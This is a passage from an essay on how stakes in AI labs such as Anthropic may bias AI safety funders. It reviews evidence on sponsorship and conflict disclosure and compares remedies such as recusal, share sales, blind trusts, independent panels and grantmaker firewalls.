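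No one can observe what the nonprofits would have written without the money. Some may have changed their position, while others may have already agreed with the company but lacked the money to comment. In either case, the comments would mislead a regulator who took them for independent support.

In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand and colleagues also looked at whether corporate foundations gave more in a congressional district after its representative joined a committee important to the company. They estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount was about 2.5 times what companies gave through political action committees.

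These findings apply best to gifts that a lab makes itself. Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, TNW reports, and some of those nonprofits may later comment on AI rules. The studies apply much less to a foundation like Good Ventures, which has no products to regulate and works with grantmakers who have their own priorities. They also measured comments that nonprofits made, but the worry about campaigns is mostly about what nonprofits don't say. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Bombardini explained that the researchers could see gifts from a company's foundation in the tax data, but not gifts from the company itself. The data would also miss gifts from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which files no foundation tax return.

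### Sponsored drug and device studies

Medical research has better evidence on what happens when a company pays to test its own product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the health research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 60% of independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80% of sponsored ones would.

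By the usual measures of quality, the sponsored studies were about as good as the others, and they were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Companies can also influence a study through choices that those measures don't capture, such as what to compare the drug with and which results to publish. Part of the gap could have nothing to do with bias if companies mostly pay for trials of products that are likely to work.

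The closest match in AI to the drug studies is work by a firm like Accenture, which Anthropic pays to evaluate Anthropic. Epoch's paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind is also fairly close, although Epoch insists on editorial independence and a benchmark usually tests many companies' models. The 34% figure from drug studies can't be applied to AI risk reviews, because a risk review addresses a different kind of question and far too few exist to compare.

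METR takes no money from the companies it reviews, so the finding about sponsorship doesn't apply to it directly. But Anthropic, like a drug company, can control what the public sees. It redacted most of METR's best evidence, which made it harder for others to check whether the conclusions followed. METR can't fix that by refusing lab money or by having more donors.

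## Disclosure, recusal and separation rules for donors

METR can refuse gifts from lab employees, but it can't control how a donor with Anthropic shares treats a proposal to campaign against Anthropic. That depends on the law and on rules that donors and their advisers set for themselves. The remedies range from sending a manager a private note to selling the shares. Most address only one or two of the four ways a tie to a lab can soften funding: money, access, belief and guesswork by grantees.

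### Coefficient Giving's rules for its staff

According to Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of an internal document, each person who investigates grants must list relationships and financial interests that could affect their work, and update the list at least once a year. The list includes relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. The legal team reviews it and recommends a response. The mildest is to tell the people who approve the grant about the tie. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer assess the proposal, and the strongest is recusal, where the investigator steps out of the decision.

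Coefficient bars its staff from trading shares in companies on its restricted list. The published rule doesn't ban owning such shares, so a new employee who already had some could apparently keep them, and might be unable to sell. Coefficient doesn't appear to publish the list, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is on it.

The policy also discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, because a director owes loyalty to the organisation. The version Open Philanthropy had online in August 2025 did not include this advice. The new wording would not clearly have applied to Luke Muehlhauser's board seat at Anthropic, because Anthropic is a company, but the general rules would have required him to disclose it.

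These rules mainly address access. One example of a continuing conflict in the older version was a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Holden Karnofsky's situation was less familiar because his wife was an executive at a company that grantees might attack. A conflict like his would make a grantmaker too reluctant to fund a group rather than too eager.

The policy probably works less well when a conflict makes an investigator reluctant to consider a grant. Investigators must tell their managers about a conflict at the start of an investigation or a renewal. If an investigator with friends at Anthropic reads an email from a protest group and decides not to investigate, the conflict may never be disclosed. Coefficient could reduce this problem by having someone with no ties to the lab read every proposal for an adversarial campaign before a colleague turns it down. Coefficient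 probably receives few such proposals, so this would take little staff time.

Recusal also requires a replacement reviewer. Under the policy, the response to a conflict depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative is available. Few people evaluate AI safety grants, and many of them know people at Anthropic. If everyone with a friend there stepped aside, the remaining reviewers might know much less about AI, while replacements for only the closest friends might have similar loyalties.

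### No published rule for the donors

Coefficient's policy covers its team members but not the investments of the donors whose money they direct, and Coefficient doesn't appear to have published a separate policy on those investments. A grant investigator with a few thousand dollars of Anthropic shares would have to disclose them if they overlapped with the investigator's grants, but no published rule appears to cover the stake that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave to a nonprofit, worth an estimated $6.6 billion in late November 2026.

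The couple are involved in the grantmaking. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, and they work closely with Coefficient, which they co-founded, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an article from Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy.

A donor who sits on a foundation's board can have a conflict of interest much as an employee can, because money in the foundation no longer belongs to the donor and the foundation gets tax advantages for serving the public. The gap in the rules for donors exists because conflict policies usually protect an organisation's money from its employees, on the assumption that donors don't need protection from themselves.

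A rule for donors will also matter more if Coefficient attracts Anthropic's executives as donors. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, Semafor reported. Coefficient could ask any donor with a large stake in a lab to disclose it and stay out of decisions about campaigns against that lab. The main drawback for Coefficient is that some donors might take their money elsewhere.

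### What tax returns show about a stake

US law can make a stake in a lab public, depending on who owns the stake. Private foundations report corporate stock and other investments on separate lines of the balance sheet in their tax return, Form 990-PF, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF*. The IRS must make these returns public, including the attachments in which foundations usually list individual holdings. ProPublica's summary of Good Ventures' finances, however, gives only totals.

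Form 990-PF returns come out too late to show how much a donor has at stake at the time of a decision. If Good Ventures received the Anthropic shares in early 2025, its return for the year to June 2025 would list them at roughly $500 million. That return was due by May 2026, when the stake was probably worth more than ten times as much. The returns also omit shares that the donor still owns personally.

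Donor-advised funds reveal much less, because the organisation that runs them files one return for all the accounts. Donors can still choose to disclose their grants. In November 2026 Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, and Canelakes could name the first four recipients, including a food bank. Anthropic's employees could publish their grants too, but those who fund Anthropic's critics have the most reason not to.

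### Legal limits on what a foundation may own

Congress restricted foundations' business holdings in 1969 to stop people from keeping control of a company by giving it to their own foundation, according to an IRS text. A private foundation and its insiders, such as major donors and managers, may together generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people control the company. The penalty is a tax of 10% of the value of the holdings above the limit, followed by 200% if the foundation still doesn't sell, according to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*.

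The excess business holdings rule barely restricts a minority stake in a lab. A foundation may always keep up to 2% of a company, according to the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, and 2% of a company worth $1 trillion is $20 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake is below 1%.

The limit could affect Anthropic's founders if they gave together. Their special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, is held through a company, and the IRS treats a company's holdings as belonging to its owners in proportion to their stakes. If the special share counts as voting stock, a joint foundation would exceed the 20% limit from the start and could keep only 2% of Anthropic. The founders have pledged about 7.5% of the company, so the foundation would have to sell most of what they gave. Seven separate foundations with about 1% each would probably avoid the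 limit if the IRS did not treat them as related.

The limit probably doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI, because the foundation is legally a public charity.

Self-dealing rules bar most transactions between a private foundation and its insiders. An IRS training text from 1983 treats a sale of the foundation's business holdings to insiders as a breach, so a donor can't buy lab shares back from their foundation at a favorable price before the lab goes public. The rules don't stop a donor from protecting a lab by refusing a grant to a protest group, because the refusal isn't a transaction with an insider.

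### How disclosure made advisers more biased

Even full disclosure might not reduce bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) presents experimental evidence that disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser more biased, and argues that people do not discount the advice enough after the disclosure.

Their experiment, which Cain also described in a dissertation of the same name, used 147 students and six jars of coins. Students acting as advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to another student, the estimator, who saw the jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, the advisers also earned more for accuracy. In the other two, they earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the estimators in only one of these groups were told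 about the conflict.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

With disclosure, conflicted advisers exaggerated more than twice as far beyond what they privately believed. Estimators became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the higher advice. The advice rose by $4, while the gap between it and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50. Estimators earned $1.25 a round with disclosure and $1.59 without it, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

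The jars were a flawed test because people tended to underestimate their value, so exaggerated advice could accidentally help. With disclosure, the average guess was within two cents of the true average of $18.16, but errors were larger because the guesses were more scattered. The researchers then ran a second experiment with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers in this experiment had much better information about prices. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394.

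The researchers proposed that advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect listeners to discount the advice, or because having given a warning makes them feel less guilty about bias. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that a later experiment supported the second explanation, since people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. The evidence for the first explanation was more mixed, because some advisers became more restrained when they expected listeners to discount extreme advice.

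The closest equivalent at Coefficient is a grant investigator who tells the approvers about a friend at Anthropic and then recommends against funding a campaign. After disclosing the friendship, the investigator may feel freer to argue the friend's side, which is a reason to prefer an independent reviewer to disclosure alone. Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped people discount conflicted advice, but only in nearly perfect conditions: the listener had to get both opinions at once, know which adviser had the conflict, and be able to see that the advice was biased.

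Another of their experiments is relevant to how grantees behave. Advisers told people which of two dice to roll for a prize, and some advisers gained if the person picked the clearly worse die. When these advisers hid their interest, 52% of people followed the bad advice, compared with 81% when the advisers disclosed it, even though disclosure made people trust the advice less. People felt pressure to help the adviser and didn't want to imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell considerably when somebody else secretly told them about the conflict.

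If a donor tells a nonprofit directly about their Anthropic shares, the nonprofit may similarly feel it should protect them, so disclosure could make grantees' guesswork worse. A public register that the donor doesn't mention in conversation would probably do less harm, though a grantee that depends on the donor for salaries has more to lose than a person rolling dice.

### When disclosure reduces bias

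Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports experiments in which advisers helped strangers guess how many dots in a grid were filled. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure made their advice worse: it was too high by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 without disclosure. In a second experiment, advisers could choose between a fair payment scheme and one that rewarded overestimates. Without disclosure, 63% chose the latter, but only 33% did when disclosure was compulsory. The average advice became much more accurate, and the share of advisees who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

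In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% chose to have a conflict of interest when nobody would learn of it, 16% when they had to disclose it, and 23% when disclosure was voluntary. The difference between compulsory and voluntary disclosure could have been due to chance. But when disclosure was voluntary, advisees learned if an adviser had declined to disclose, so silence looked suspicious. Nobody gets such a notice when AI safety donors say nothing about their investments.

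These results suggest that disclosure would discourage new conflicts of interest more than it would resolve existing ones. A donor deciding whether to invest in a lab, or a grantmaker offered a board seat, might decline if the tie would become public. Disclosure would do less about shares bought in 2021, and a grantmaker can't reasonably avoid a conflict that comes through a spouse.

The effect of disclosure also depends on the professional setting. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure usually reduced bias among practising financial and medical advisers, whose professional norms often put clients first. Among people playing the role of adviser, it tended to increase bias when they thought self-interest was normal. Like the professionals, grantmakers have a duty to somebody else, but they have no licensing body and no agreed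 code for dealing with labs.

In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) responded to several studies that were more favourable to disclosure. In one, advisers knew the true value so precisely that many had to tell an obvious lie to profit, and feedback then exposed them. In another, anyone who chose to punish a bad adviser was certain to succeed. Cain and Banker objected that real conflicts of interest more often produce sincere mistakes that nobody can prove. This objection applies strongly to campaign grants, because nobody can measure their effects.

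Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers who cared about their reputations, and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In AI safety funding, by contrast, nonprofits compete for a few donors and can't easily leave one who treats them badly.

Disclosure can also make people trust an honest person less. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) studied this problem in cases where the adviser's recommendation was good. A donor who rejects a badly planned lawsuit against Anthropic for good reasons will look worse after disclosing a stake. But if the stake later became public anyway, secrecy would only have postponed the harm to the donor.

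### Giving away or selling the shares

Giving the shares to a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, shifts the financial risk from the donor to the nonprofit's grant budget. If a donor gives shares directly to an AI safety group and the group keeps them, the conflict of interest passes to the people who are supposed to criticise the lab. The group can prevent this by selling the shares as soon as it is allowed to.

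Selling and buying other assets closes the money route much more completely. On the same assumptions as in the earlier illustration, a campaign for a pause would cost the holder of a $6.6 billion stake $33 million in expectation. After the sale of nine-tenths of the stake, the expected cost is $3.3 million:

$660 million × 0.01 × 0.5 = $3.3 million

But selling lab shares removes a donor's financial reason to oppose a pause only if the new assets wouldn't lose value in a pause too. Shares in chip makers would also fall if governments ordered one, and ordinary index funds are heavily invested in AI companies. Donors like Jaan Tallinn, who hold AI shares as a mission hedge, can't completely remove that financial reason without giving up the hedge, because an investment that gains from fast AI progress will usually lose from a pause.

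The largest cost of selling may be lost returns. If the couple's nonprofit had sold its Anthropic shares for $500 million in early 2025, it would have missed out on about $6.1 billion by late November 2026, before counting whatever it earned on the proceeds. That is roughly ten years of the couple's giving at their 2025 rate. But the price could also have collapsed, and a donor deciding today doesn't know whether it will rise or fall.

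The loss of influence from selling is smaller. An early investor may affect who joins a startup's board, but a shareholder with less than 1% of a listed company has little power to lose. A donor can also keep talking to Anthropic's leaders after selling, so selling won't help if the donor avoided criticising the lab to protect that access or a friendship.

Most holders of Anthropic shares can't sell them yet. Canelakes reports a restriction of up to 180 days, which would end in mid-May 2027 or somewhat earlier, so a donor who still owned shares in December 2026 had not necessarily chosen to keep them. After the restriction ends, a donor's decision to keep or sell will be more informative. A donor could commit in advance to selling a fixed portion of their stake each quarter. Without a schedule, a donor who planned to sell soon would have a reason to postpone any grant that might lower the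 share price until after the sale.

### Blind trusts

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what the trust holds. No major AI safety donor appears to have announced one for shares in a lab. Such a trust would work poorly at first, because the donor knows what went into it. It becomes blind only once the trustee has sold the lab shares, or could have sold them without the donor knowing.

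A trustee with an ordinary duty to get good returns might also keep the Anthropic shares for years. The donor would then probably assume the trust still held them, and could remain just as cautious about campaigns. If the donor tells the trustee to sell everything, the trust achieves little more than an open sale would.

The US government sometimes takes nearly the opposite approach, which relies on officials knowing what they own and avoiding assets that could create conflicts of interest. One official's ethics agreement, published by the Office of Government Ethics, required account managers to get the official's approval before buying most assets other than cash and qualifying diversified funds. The official also promised to step out of any matter where a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. A foundation could copy this approach more cheaply than it could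 run a blind trust, and outsiders could check whether it had kept its word.

### An independent panel with its own budget

A donor could also give money to a panel that funds critics of the labs and let the panel choose the grants. None of the large donors with lab shares appears to have done exactly this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest, but Tallinn still sets each evaluator's weight and can adjust the results.

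A stronger version would fund the panel in cash several years in advance and give the donor no veto. Panel members would own no lab shares and have no close friends or relatives at a lab. The funding could be small compared with the stake. One percent of a $6.6 billion stake is $66 million, enough to cover PauseAI US's annual budget 150 times.

Such a panel would address the problem of money and, if its members really had no ties, most of the problem of access. A group planning a campaign against Anthropic would also know where to apply and would not have to guess what the donor thought. The panel would help with the problem of belief only if its members disagreed about whether protest works. If the donor appointed only people who shared the donor's views, the panel could turn down every protest group without the donor interfering.

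The donor would have to accept some embarrassment, since a panel might fund a protest that ended in arrests or a lawsuit the donor considered foolish. The panel could also give the donor's main grantmakers an excuse to stop considering critics, since they could refer them all to the panel. It might then increase the number of small campaigns but make it harder for any of them to become large.

### A firewall at the grantmaker

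Donors with Anthropic ties could build the firewall that the forum commenter Jason suggested by committing an AI safety budget for several years and learning about individual grants only after they were final. The staff could then fund a campaign against Anthropic without asking permission from anyone whose foundation owned Anthropic shares.

Recusal would be harder for Good Ventures than for most foundations, because Moskovitz and Tuna are so involved with Coefficient. They could still withdraw from decisions about labs and stay involved in global health and other causes. But they would lose oversight of some of their most controversial grants and still be blamed for them, which Moskovitz might reasonably object to.

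A firewall also doesn't address conflicts of interest from the staff's own friendships and careers. If an investigator hopes to work at Anthropic, hiding the proposal from Moskovitz doesn't remove that conflict. Staff would also know that the donors could cut the next budget, so a five-year funding commitment would protect them better than a one-year commitment.

No rule can or should completely stop donors' beliefs from affecting what they fund. A donor who sincerely thinks protests are harmful is entitled not to fund them, and the best protection against a mistaken belief is other funders who don't share it. The table gives the likely effect of each remedy if donors and staff follow it properly.

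| Remedy | Money | Access | Belief | Guesswork by grantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | May discourage new stakes; existing ones remain | May discourage new ties | Little effect | Could make it worse |
| Staff recusal | Covers staff's own shares only | Helps if an untied reviewer is available | Little effect | Little effect |
| Giving shares to a nonprofit | Ends personal loss; the grant budget may still depend on the lab | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
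| Selling and diversifying | Mostly closed if the new assets include little AI | No effect | Little effect | Helps a little if grantees know |
| Blind trust | Helps only once the donor thinks the shares may be gone | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Independent panel with its own budget | Closed for the panel's grants | Mostly closed if members have no ties | Helps if members disagree | Mostly closed for groups that can apply |
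| Firewall between donors and grantmakers | Mostly closed while the budget is guaranteed | Covers donors' friends but not staff's | Little effect | Helps if grantees trust it |
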